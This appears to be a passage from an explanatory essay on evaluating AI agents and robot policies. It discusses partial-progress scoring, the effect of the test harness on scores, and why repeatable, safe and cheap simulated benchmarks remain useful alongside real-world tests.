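A robot that scores zero on a benchmark may still be able to do part of a task. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) uses an AI model to estimate from videos how far each attempt got. In RoboDojo's real-robot videos, a policy called Spirit v1.5 never completed a task, but it got at least a quarter of the way in 66.7% of attempts and at least halfway in 29.2%. These rough estimates suggest that it could often begin a task.

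Low scores are still evidence that a model lacks an ability. AMP1 gave every model the same tools, and with the same harness, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 35.2% of the time and Opus 5.5 succeeded 82.8% of the time. The harness is unlikely to explain that difference. The evidence is stronger if a model fails in several harnesses, including one designed for it, or if people succeed with exactly the same images and commands.

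The distinction may not matter to someone deciding whether to use a particular product. If an agent can't book a train with the software its developer supplies, the customer doesn't get a ticket, even if the model could have booked one in a better harness. The distinction matters much more to anyone who treats a low score as proof that a model lacks a dangerous skill and is therefore safe.

### Why controlled benchmarks are still useful

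A controlled benchmark is useful even when its scores poorly predict performance elsewhere, because it lets researchers find out what caused a result. This is the best argument against testing agents only on live websites and real robots.

One reason is repeatability. WebShop's search engine always returns the same products for the same query, so when a researcher changes an agent, any difference in results comes from the change or from the agent's own randomness. Nobody can rerun the 2022 Amazon test, because the products and the search engine have changed. Even RoboArena keeps conditions alike only within each pair of attempts. That is enough to rank policies, but makes it hard to tell whether a new version has improved at a particular task.

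Real-world tests also carry safety risks that simulated ones don't. During RoboDojo's real-world tests, a policy called DM0 often moved the arm so erratically that someone had to watch it closely or intervene. In simulation, the same movements would only have lowered its score.

Controlled tests can also be run in large enough numbers for detailed diagnosis. Bagherieh and colleagues ran AMP1 with Gemini 4 Argon through 7,350 simulated attempts. AMP1's successful real attempts averaged 280 seconds, so the same number of real attempts at that pace would take one robot almost 24 days of continuous operation, not counting the time to put the objects back. *RoboWorld* reproduced RoboArena's evaluation of eight policies with about 100 hours of computing on a single graphics processor.

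Real tests can be fairly quick too. RoboDojo reports 180 real attempts in 202 minutes, or about 67 seconds each, using a standard workstation and the much faster π0.5. But removing the depth sensor, changing the lighting and trying a dozen other models would have taken more than an afternoon. Simulators make such experiments practical, and the results often reveal why a robot fails.

The fact that simulated tests are repeatable, safe and cheap justifies relying on them only if researchers sometimes check the simulator against reality. Habitat's tests had all three advantages while its simulated robots were sliding along walls, and running more of them would only have given a more precise measure of the wrong skill.
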